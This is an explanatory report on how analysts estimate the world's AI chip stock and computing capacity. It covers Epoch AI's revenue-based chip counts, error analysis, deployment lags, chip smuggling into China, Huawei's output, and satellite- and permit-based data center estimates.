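Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion in combined revenue from AI chips and networking in its fiscal year 2024. Its executives have said that custom AI chips make up 65% to 70% of this, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion. The other main buyer that year was Meta, whose spending of $987 million became public because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Epoch AI subtracts Meta's spending and estimates that Google spent $7 billion to $7.5 billion.

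The figure for 2025 is less certain. Broadcom's AI revenue was about $20 billion, of which roughly $13 billion came from custom chips. Epoch AI assumes Google accounted for about 90% of that, or about $12 billion. This is consistent with other analysts' estimates of $11 billion to $13 billion. It also fits the growth in Google's total capital spending, which rose by about 75%. If TPU spending grew at the same rate, it would have reached $12 billion to $13 billion.

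Next comes the price, and Google doesn't say what it pays. Epoch AI adds up the cost of a chip's parts, including the silicon, the memory and the packaging that joins them, and then adds Broadcom's profit:

price = cost / (1 − gross margin)

The parts for a TPU v6e cost $1,600 to $1,900, and Epoch AI assumes a margin of 50% to 65%. At a cost of $1,750, that gives a price of $3,500 to $5,000. Most of the uncertainty in the price therefore comes from the margin, even though the cost takes far more work to calculate. The evidence on margins consists largely of Tan's remarks on earnings calls. In early 2026, for example, Tan firmly rejected a suggestion that margins were only 45% to 50%.

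The formula becomes more sensitive to the assumed margin as margins rise. Epoch AI also applied it to Nvidia's B200, which costs about $6,400 to make. Raising the margin from 75% to 80% increases the estimated price from $25,600 to $32,000. Even the higher estimate is near the bottom of the $30,000 to $40,000 range that Huang had announced. Reported revenue and actual prices, when both are available, are better evidence than the cost of the parts.

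Broadcom's newer customers have made Google's share harder to isolate. Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. By then it was also shipping TPUs for Anthropic and custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. An estimator has to subtract the OpenAI and Meta chips to count all TPUs, and Anthropic's TPUs as well to count only Google's own fleet.

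AMD's AI chip revenue has to be estimated first, because the company reports a single revenue figure for its data center division, which sells both Instinct AI chips and ordinary server processors. AMD disclosed that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024 and passed $1 billion in the second quarter. Epoch AI uses these figures to estimate that Instinct made up about 30% of the division's revenue in the first quarter of 2024, rising to 47% in the fourth.

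Epoch AI had no such anchor for the second quarter of 2025, when new export controls blocked sales of AMD's chip for China and the new MI325X sold poorly. It assumed that Instinct chips made up 25% to 40% of AMD's $3.24 billion in data center revenue, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. The top of that range is 1.6 times the bottom, and the assumed price of an MI325X, $10,000 to $20,000, adds further uncertainty. The resulting estimate is 27,000 MI325X chips, with a 90% interval from 16,000 to 44,000.

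These wide ranges have little effect on the world total. Epoch AI estimates that AMD sold about 200,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2025, compared with Nvidia's 2.4 million. The ranges matter more for particular owners, since AMD chips made up about a fifth of the capacity Meta owned at the end of that year.

For Amazon and Huawei, the method gives way to counts from the company or from outside analysts.

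### How the errors combine

The table for Nvidia varied only the price, but the revenue split and the hardware share are uncertain too. Epoch AI varies all three together in a Monte Carlo simulation. For Blackwell in the quarter above, one draw might combine a hardware share of 98% of revenue with a price of $35,000, which gives 308,000 chips, while another might combine 96% with $40,000, which gives 264,000.

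Epoch AI's 90% interval for the number of chips is narrower than the range from a calculation that takes the worst case for every input. The interval spans a factor of 1.37, and the assumed Blackwell prices span a factor of 1.27. If the errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the squares of their widths add, so the other inputs must contribute a factor of about 1.22. The worst-case calculation would multiply 1.27 by 1.22 to get 1.55. The simulation gives a narrower interval because a draw rarely combines an extreme price with an extreme value for everything else.

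Adding up quarterly estimates reduces the percentage error less when the quarters share the same mistake. If four equal quarters each have an independent error of 17%, the year's total has an error of 8.5%. But an analyst who has overestimated what Nvidia's customers pay has probably done so in all four quarters, and then the year's total is also off by 17%.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which describes the database of these estimates, gives a typical 90% interval of about a factor of two. For the third quarter of 2025, the factor was 1.4 for Nvidia's B300, the successor to the B200, and 1.6 for Google's TPU v6e. It was 3.3 for the TPU v7, which was just entering production. There were so few of these chips that a small error in their share of Google's spending would change the estimated number by a large percentage.

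### Why the chip mix matters

Two versions of an estimate can differ mainly because they assume a different mix of chips rather than a different number. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that a January 2026 revision to the TPU model raised the estimated computing capacity by 36%, but the number of chips by only 5% and their cost by 3%. Experts had persuaded Epoch AI that Google switches production quickly from one generation to the next, so Epoch AI shifted estimated spending from older TPUs to newer ones.

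The table below explains the difference. It shows what $1 billion buys at Epoch AI's central prices.

| Chip | Price | Chips per $1 billion | H100e per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | $12,200 | 82,000 | 12,000 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 (2024) | $28,200 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | $37,200 | 27,000 | 68,000 |
| Nvidia GB300 | $43,000 | 23,000 | 59,000 |
| AMD MI300X | $12,500 | 80,000 | 106,000 |
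| Google TPU v5e | $2,700 | 370,000 | 74,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 244,000 | 226,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | $12,000 | 83,000 | 194,000 |

Attributing $1 billion of revenue to the v6e instead of the v5e cuts the estimated number of chips by a third but triples the estimated computing capacity. The estimated number of chips still rose slightly in the January revision, probably because Epoch AI also lowered its estimates of Broadcom's margins and therefore of TPU prices.

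Analysts can make the same mistake with Nvidia's sales. Assigning $1 billion of GB200 revenue to Hopper overstates the number of chips by about 30% and understates their capacity by roughly half. The H20 is the most extreme case. At central prices, it made up more than 25% of the chips in the quarter worked through above but less than 4% of their capacity.

The table also shows that the amount of compute a dollar buys changes over time. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 of 2016, an improvement of about 1.5-fold a year. But compute per dollar doesn't rise with every new chip. The GB300 costs more than the GB200, and because the two have the same peak 8-bit performance in Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on the GB300 buys about 14% less capacity. Buyers pay the extra largely for memory, which H100e doesn't measure. An estimator who assumed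 steady improvement in compute per dollar would have overestimated the capacity Nvidia sold in late 2025, when customers were moving to the GB300.

Growth figures are just as sensitive to the mix of chips. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, while the combined capacity of each quarter's shipments doubled to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

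### From chips sold to chips running

A chip maker records a sale when it delivers the hardware, often to a company that still has to build it into a server. The server must then reach a data center and be installed. Epoch AI assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters, but the evidence for this is thin. The best evidence comes from the cloud company CoreWeave, which reported about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it, and later cut that to weeks. New designs can take much longer. Overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations for months in early 2025, after Nvidia had already counted the sales.

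If the lag is the same for every chip, the running stock today equals the total sold up to one lag ago. For a stock that grows by a factor G each year, with a lag of L years,

share running = 1 / G^L

| Growth of the stock per year | Half a quarter's lag | One quarter | Two quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 98% | 96% | 91% |
| 2-fold | 92% | 84% | 71% |
| 3-fold | 87% | 76% | 58% |
| 3.7-fold | 85% | 72% | 52% |

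A three-month delay before chips start running matters when the stock of chips is growing fast, though it would hardly be worth modeling in a mature industry. Epoch AI estimates that Google's stock grew about 3.7-fold in 2025, which explains why so many of its chips were still idle at the end of the year. Fast growth also means that the range of plausible lags produces a much wider range of estimates for the number of running chips.

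Estimates that apply a single lag to all chips tend to understate how many are in operation. Epoch AI describes an extreme case in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start almost at once. If the stock triples each year, all of the fast third and a third of the slow chips are running, for a total of 56%. A uniform one-year lag would give only 33%. Using the average lag of eight months would give 48%, which is still too low because fast growth makes the most recent deliveries the largest.

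Chips also wear out, fail, or become too costly to run. Epoch AI thinks they typically last three to six years but subtracts nothing for retirement or failure. That choice is reasonable for now because older chips make up little of the total. Its table shows about 0.3 million H100e for 2022 and 1.3 million for 2023, out of a total of around 20 million by the end of 2025. Scrapping every chip sold in 2022 would have reduced that total by less than 2%, and scrapping those from 2023 as well would have reduced it by 8%.

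The same check works for gradual failure. If sales grow at a continuous rate r and a fraction d of the chips fails each year, the surviving stock is r / (r + d) of everything sold. At 2.6-fold growth a year, r is about 0.96, and an illustrative failure rate of 5% a year lowers the stock by 5%. With growth of only 20% a year, the same failure rate would lower it by 22%. Fast growth therefore makes the deployment lag more important and retirement less so. If chip sales level off, analysts will need evidence on retirement that they mostly lack today. An earlier Epoch AI series for Nvidia alone does appear to allow for retirement, since its total for the Volta generation, launched in 2017, falls by about a quarter during 2023.

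### Global totals and their growth

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, more than 10 million of them in that year, according to Epoch AI. This total leaves out some smaller designers, which Epoch AI thinks account for less than 10% of the stock. Chips made in China or smuggled there need separate evidence. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million H100e. Much of the difference is because Nvidia's figures then ended in October.

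The quarterly table shows about 7 million H100e sold by the end of 2024, so cumulative sales nearly tripled to 20 million in 2025. With that growth and a lag of one quarter, about 15 million of the 20 million would have been running at the end of 2025. The full range of lags gives 12 million to 17 million.

The most recent estimate of growth is Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published in October 2026. It finds that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, when Nvidia's customers rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant. They may also reflect a pause between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no revenue from its next chips, called Rubin, by the end of July.

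That growth rate describes sales of new chips, and the total stock can grow at a different rate. If sales have grown 2.5-fold a year for long enough, the latest quarter accounts for about a fifth of all the capacity ever sold. If quarterly sales then stayed at that level, the stock would still grow 1.8-fold over the following year.

In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that "total available computing capacity" had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, but it fitted that trend to quarterly sales rather than total capacity. The fall from 3.3 to 2.5 does not show that growth suddenly slowed in 2026, since the earlier period included the surge of 2023. The earlier estimate may also be slightly too high. AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter the table only in 2024, when they supply about a quarter of the first quarter's capacity, so some of the apparent growth may come from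 counting more companies.

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the stock of computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. That growth would imply an increase from the roughly 12 million H100e sold by mid-2025 to a little over 30 million by mid-2026. It also found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, using an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

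## Chips that sales records miss or misplace

Nvidia's revenue includes the chips that smugglers later took to China, so the estimate of about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 already counts them, but sales records show the wrong holder. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by then. That is about 3% of the world's stock but roughly a third of the compute in China, so the error is minor for a global total but serious for an estimate of China's share.

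ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds up China's compute from four sources.

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | Range | In global sales records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Counted in China |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Counted outside China |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Partly missing |
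| Chips used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Counted outside China |

The total is about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Remote use is the largest item and is generally legal under US rules. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would answer.

A country that plans to break a treaty has a strong reason to keep its chips out of the records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends that verifiers track chips and their supply chain instead of searching for secret data centers, but this only works if they can prevent smuggling. The paper also warns that sites with only about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. At 5,000 H100e per site, the smuggled chips would fill more than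 130 sites.

### Two routes to a smuggling estimate

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI made two estimates of how many chips reached China despite the restrictions in 2024 and 2025. One starts from evidence that chips left legitimate supply chains, and the other from evidence of chips on sale inside China.

The diversion estimate begins with a list of 12 alleged cases that total about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, or about 141,000 H100e. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The 50,000-chip gap equals about 111,000 H100e.

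Nobody has proved that all of these chips reached China, so Epoch AI counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. At the midpoints, the whole list comes to about 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI multiplies this by 80% to allow for false or exaggerated reports, which leaves about 150,000. It then divides by 25%, its central assumption for the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have detected, to get about 600,000.

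Epoch AI's full simulation gives 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because the detection rate is uncertain. In the simple calculation, a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million and a rate of 80% gives 190,000. The report puts the upper end of the assumed range at 80% in its main text but at 60% in a footnote. A rate of 60% would give about 250,000.

Epoch AI estimates resales by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, and Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150. Sales per dealer are much less certain, ranging from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Each simulated dealer gets its own sales figure, so high and low values partly cancel, but a shared factor also raises or lowers sales for all dealers together. After allowing for chips that never pass through a dealer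 reporters could find, Epoch AI estimates 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging simulated values from each, with more weight on the diversion estimate. The combined estimate is 660,000, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Treating the two as independent measurements of the same quantity would give a similar answer, about 600,000. Both methods narrow the interval, which is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. They may be related, because some cases and news reports inform both estimates. It is also unsurprising that the two estimates agree, because the top of each one's interval is nine or ten times the bottom.

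### Whether known cases reveal unknown ones

The diversion estimate assumes that reported smuggling equals the detection rate times actual smuggling. The detection rate can't be calculated directly, because nobody has learned the true total for any period, so Epoch AI drew on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It is hard to know whether those rates apply to chip smuggling. US investigators can't inspect a random sample of data centers in China, the way tax authorities audit people at random to find out how much evasion they usually miss.

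A single detection rate is also doubtful when the cases differ so much in size. If investigators catch 60% of the volume in schemes as large as the top two but only 10% in small ones, the estimate falls from about 600,000 to 450,000 H100e. Small schemes then account for half of the total, though they make up only about 15% of the known volume.

Ecologists can estimate a detection rate from two samples. They tag the animals in the first sample, release them, and see how many tagged animals turn up in the second. If the samples are independent and every animal is equally easy to catch,

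total = first sample × second sample / number in both

The lists of diversion and resale cases can serve as the samples. They cover about 282,000 and 53,000 H100e, and five cases totaling about 9,000 H100e appear on both. If we assume every allegation is true, the formula gives 1.6 million H100e.

Most of the resale list is a single item, the more than $1 billion in chips that the *Financial Times* reported on sale in China in mid-2025. Epoch AI can't tell how many of those came from the alleged Supermicro scheme. If all of them did, the overlap would be the entire resale list and the formula would give 282,000, which would mean that no smuggling had gone unnoticed. Depending on this one unknown overlap, the answer can fall anywhere in the published interval. The lists also aren't independent, because a single news report can put a case on both, which makes the formula's answer too low.

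Smuggling estimates have changed a lot as cases came to light. In 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged that smugglers could move thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), written for CNAS by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, gave a central estimate of about 140,000 for 2024. ChinaTalk raised its central estimate for 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment. If the earlier figure had made enough allowance for undetected schemes, finding one should have raised it less, because it would already have included some of that smuggling.

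ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 H100e and Epoch AI's 660,000 do not independently confirm each other, because ChinaTalk takes its 2024 figure from CNAS and Epoch AI borrows much of CNAS's model of the resale market. The two estimates are closer in number of chips, at about 378,000 and 466,000. Much of the remaining difference in H100e comes from the chip mix, since Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's faster Blackwell models.

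### Huawei's output

Huawei's Ascend chips are the leading Chinese AI chips, but analysts disagree on how many exist. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce under secretary, told Congress that Huawei's "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Three months later, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the research firm SemiAnalysis put the year's output at 805,000 in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

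The table converts the main figures to H100e at the rates implied by Epoch AI's totals, about 0.35 per chip for the older 910B and 0.77 for the 910C. The Bernstein figures come from the brokerage of that name.

| 2025 figure | 910B | 910C | Total chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Not given | Not given | Up to 200,000 | Up to 70,000–154,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 392,000 |
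| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 556,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

The largest and smallest figures probably count different things. The processor in an AI chip is a piece of silicon called a die. The 910B has one and the 910C has two, so Patel and colleagues' total requires about 1.46 million dies. According to Tom's Hardware, the bank JP Morgan expected Chinese factories to make only 600,000 to 650,000 large dies for Huawei that year, enough for about 300,000 910Cs. Huawei could fill the gap from its stockpile. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that reached Huawei in violation of export controls.

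Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely in China, which would explain most of the difference. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and South Korean memory, which supports this explanation. A figure near 800,000 is therefore better for estimating installed capacity, while the lower figure is more relevant to how fast China could build chips once its stockpiles of these parts run out.

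Analysts can also mix up the years. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire cites SemiAnalysis for an output of only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. The September report by Patel and colleagues gives a similar figure, 250,000 to 300,000, but as a forecast for 2026 that covers only the 910Cs Huawei could make with Chinese memory.

Uncertainty about chip specifications widens the range of estimates further. Published 16-bit speeds for versions of the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. Those for the 910C range only from 780 to 800, and SemiAnalysis's figure for a 384-chip system works out to 781 per chip. But Huawei hasn't published an 8-bit speed for the 910C, so Epoch AI assumes it is twice the 16-bit speed. Epoch AI's interval for 2025 runs from 450,000 to 620,000 H100 equivalents.

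Researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that a 910C delivers only about 60% of an H100's performance, according to McGuire. At that rate, 600,000 of them would equal 360,000 H100s instead of 460,000. Because H100e measures theoretical peak speed, this shortfall belongs in the utilisation term, and an estimator who also lowers the H100e figure counts it twice.

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarizes newer Epoch AI estimates. Epoch AI's full report estimates Huawei's 2026 production at 1.5 million chips, nearly double the 2025 number, but their combined computing capacity at 880,000 H100e, only about two-thirds more than in 2025. Huawei's new 950 series is slower than the 910C, at about half an H100 per chip. The same method puts Nvidia's 2026 output at 23 million H100e.

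A year earlier, Patel and colleagues had predicted that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would keep Huawei below a million chips in 2026 unless it obtained more of the memory from abroad. Huawei appears to have avoided much of the shortage by designing the 950PR, which accounts for half of the estimated 1.5 million chips, around slower and more plentiful memory. A shortage of one component is therefore weak evidence of a limit on the number of chips, although it may still limit what the chips are good for. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the faster 950DT, according to TechNode (2026). That is half of the estimated production of that model in 2026, and DeepSeek intends to use them for serving users, not for training.

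### Cambricon's annual report

Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, publishes unit counts, unlike Huawei. Its 2025 annual report lists 127,673 chips produced and 117,436 sold. These figures include cheap chips for small devices. To estimate how many of those were sold, Epoch AI divides the revenue from them by an estimated price of 471 yuan, which gives 7,204 units. Subtracting these from total sales leaves about 110,000 units of the Siyuan 590, the company's main AI chip. The 471 yuan price is a rough guess, but if the true price were half that, the estimate for the 590 would fall by only about 7%.

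These counts also provide a test of the revenue method. The average price of a 590 rose from about 46,600 yuan in 2024 to 58,800 in 2025. An analyst who divided the 2025 revenue by the 2024 price would have estimated 139,000 chips, 26% too many.

The chip's speed is more uncertain than the number sold. Epoch AI uses a reported 8-bit speed equal to 0.26 H100e, which puts 2025 sales at about 29,000 H100e. Doubling a 16-bit figure from another source would give 0.35 H100e per chip and a total of 38,000. Epoch AI's sales data also omits several other Chinese designers, whose combined sales total about 160,000 H100e by ChinaTalk's counts. That is less than 1% of the world's stock and about 6% of China's compute.

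### A check at Horinger

If Huawei has sold as many chips as the higher estimates imply, some should be in large data centers that can be seen from above. Cottier and Bye (2026) looked for them at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They estimated from the cooling equipment in satellite images that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts of IT power. Blurred fan blades and water vapor suggested that three of the buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power in use at 170 megawatts, after allowing for a reported rack occupancy of about 76%.

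Cottier and Bye concluded that the site was running about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, and the site would hold about 11% of the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026.

The check is only partly independent of the sales estimates because the images are evidence of power, not of chip type. Cottier and Bye inferred which chips were inside from what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened. If the buildings held H100s instead, 170 megawatts would run about 117,000 of them. An analyst using such images could therefore mistake smuggled Nvidia chips for Ascends.

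A second site makes the Commerce Department's figure harder to accept as a count of all Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100e at another campus in Inner Mongolia, or about 160,000 910Cs, which would bring the total for the two sites to roughly 265,000. Huawei made only about 50,000 910Cs in 2024. If it made at most 200,000 Ascends in 2025, the two sites would have taken all the chips from both years and some from 2026. The estimates for both sites are too uncertain to show whether the 2025 total was nearer 600,000 or 800,000. It is unclear whose models run at either site. Huawei owns the Horinger chips but probably serves many customers with them, and Epoch AI describes the Ulanqab chips only as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance".

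## From electricity and buildings to computing capacity

The Horinger estimate started from cooling equipment because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. AI data centers produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. The size of that equipment indicates how much power the chips inside can draw.

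### From fans to chips

An analyst first has to find the site and rule out a warehouse or factory. Epoch AI looks for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation together. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, adds that a large building with only trucks or loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. The smaller fans on some cooling units show up clearly only in images where each pixel covers less than about 30 centimeters.

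Epoch AI then converts the cooling equipment into power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The capacity per unit comes from a statistical model that Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts capacity from visible features, such as the unit's floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. It lies between 1 and the peak PUE, the version of PUE that compares capacities.

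One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document lists their capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute make one "ton" of cooling, which removes 4,396 watts of heat. The permit figure is therefore equivalent to 211.7 MW, within 1% of the model's estimate.

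With an illustrative cooling overhead of 1.1, the building's IT power is about 191 MW. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, including Google, and at that PUE the building's total power is about 230 MW. For other owners it assumes 1.4, close to the average of 1.44 that the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports for data centers of 30 MW or more. The choice of PUE matters most when an analyst starts from total power. A facility that draws 230 MW has 191 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.2 but only 164 MW at 1.4.

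The second stage converts IT power into chips:

number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside each server. The IT overhead is the factor of 1.14 for equipment outside the servers. For servers that don't use Nvidia chips, Epoch AI combines the two into a single factor of 1.74, taken from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 rack.

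Google mostly uses its own TPUs, but this example uses Nvidia chips because their public ratings make the arithmetic easier to follow. A GB200 chip is rated at 1,200 watts, so with the factor of 1.74 it needs 2,088 watts of IT power. The Omaha building could run about 92,000 of them, which would provide 232,000 H100e at 2.53 H100e each. If the building held H100s instead, at 1,453 watts each, it would provide only 132,000 H100e.

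Epoch AI chooses between such possibilities much as it did at Horinger, by looking at which chips the owner was acquiring about one quarter before the building opened. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of TPU v6e and v7 chips. Any error in the estimated chip mix will therefore carry over to the estimate for the site. Direct disclosure of the number and type of chips is better evidence, and Epoch AI uses it when it can.

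The type of chip also affects which site counts as the largest. The table gives figures from Epoch AI for four of the biggest.

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | Capacity (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX's AI division | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
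| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |

New Carlisle has the most power but ranks third in computing capacity, presumably because Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips. Applying Abilene's ratio of capacity to power would overestimate New Carlisle's capacity by 57%.

### Where the site estimate can go wrong

The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, but the units were air-cooled condensers. The estimate was far too high for a building of that size, which exposed the mistake, but a smaller error of the same kind could easily go unnoticed.

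Even when the equipment type is identified correctly, a unit's capacity depends on how the operator runs it. Based on the specifications, the true capacity could be twice or half the model's estimate. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice, and its analysis suggests that 80% of IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value. For the Omaha building, that range is roughly 137 to 268 MW of IT power, or 166,000 to 325,000 H100e if the chips were GB200s.

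Misreading Nvidia's product names or advertised speeds in the last step can change the estimate by a factor of two, which is more than most of the uncertainty in the cooling model. Nvidia sells a "superchip", also called a GB200, that contains two of the chips counted here, so a report of 50,000 GB200s could mean 50,000 chips or 100,000. Epoch AI finds that it usually means 50,000. Nvidia's data sheets also tend to quote speeds "with sparsity", a mode that skips some of the arithmetic and doubles the advertised figure. The H100's sheet gives 3.958 × 10^15 operations per second for 8-bit numbers, and Epoch AI halves this to get the rate that defines one H100e.

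Comparing several kinds of evidence about the same site can reveal some of these mistakes. Epoch AI had six estimates of the facility power of each building at Stargate Abilene, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most consistent and trustworthy. The agreement is reassuring, though the sources may not be fully independent. For example, a company's reported power and chip count can both come from the same plan.

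### Permits, grid requests and announcements

Satellite images are best for seeing what a company has already built, so analysts rely on documents to learn what it plans to build. Air permits are among the most useful. Backup generators burn diesel, so US data centers normally need an air permit for them, and the application gives their number and size. A permit for 80 generators of 3 MW each would suggest a facility of up to 240 MW, or up to 200 MW of IT power if the facility's peak power is 1.2 times its IT power.

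That inference assumes the generators can power the whole site. Often they can, but sometimes backup capacity is far below peak demand, and Epoch AI finds this increasingly true of the largest AI data centers. If the 80 generators covered only half the load, the site would have 400 MW of IT power. Some owners also run gas turbines on site, which need separate air permits. Applications often include blueprints and the number of planned buildings, but many local governments don't publish them online, and companies may change their plans after filing.

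Grid connection requests appear earlier still, when a developer asks a utility for power. They give megawatts directly, but many of the projects may never be built. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, describes special electricity tariffs and other measures meant to weed out speculative projects. In a filing with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power markets, the US Department of Energy sought a way to track continuously whether each project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled" (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Until such tracking exists, total connection requests are a poor guide even to future capacity, and they show almost nothing about present capacity.

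Company statements range from very good to useless. Crusoe, which develops the Abilene site, published the site's power capacity and number of chips in a 2024 report. In most announcements, companies give only a headline figure in megawatts and don't specify whether it includes cooling or later phases. FAS compared announcements with satellite images of Colossus in Memphis and a data center in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, and found that official timelines and permits did not always match the activity at the sites.

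Satellite images can answer some of these questions. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 are coarse but frequent, and they show when crews clear land and finish roofs. Sharper commercial images show whether the cooling units have arrived. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, work on the second phase paused in January 2025, so an analyst who relied on the original schedule would have counted its capacity too early. Cooling can still be installed before the chips, as it was at Horinger.

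Researchers disagree about how much such images can reveal. According to FAS, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that analysts could hardly determine the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from the images. FAS accepts that satellite images can't show chips but considers them good enough for broad estimates of capacity. The Omaha example supports both views because the estimated cooling capacity was close to the documented figure, but the number of H100e depended on an assumption about the hardware inside.

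### Electricity reports and the new reporting duties

Utilities meter every large customer, but the public sees little of that data. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) runs ten electricity surveys. They collect data from the companies that produce, transmit, deliver and sell electricity (EIA, 2025). Distribution utilities must report their sales each year, but total sales don't show how much a particular data center bought. A site with its own gas plant may be easier to trace, because the plant is itself a producer. EIA's head, Tristan Abbey, described data centers as a part of the economy that "we don't have a lot of visibility into", according to Kearney.

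EIA began to address this in March 2026 with three voluntary pilot surveys. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies that operate data centers in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and planned to ask each about the energy use of at least one site. In April, Senator Warren's office (2026) published a reply in which EIA said it planned a mandatory survey after the pilots.

The national survey is now a formal proposal. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) describes a 27 November notice for an annual form, EIA-872, that would cover every US data center with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW. EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year and wants to start in 2027 with data for the previous year. The notice leaves open whether replies would be mandatory. The form also still needs federal approval, which is not guaranteed. EIA began an emergency survey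 of cryptocurrency miners in 2024 and then halted it.

EIA would publish the survey results only in aggregate. Estimators could compare their own national totals with the measured one, but they couldn't learn from the survey how much power OpenAI or Google used.

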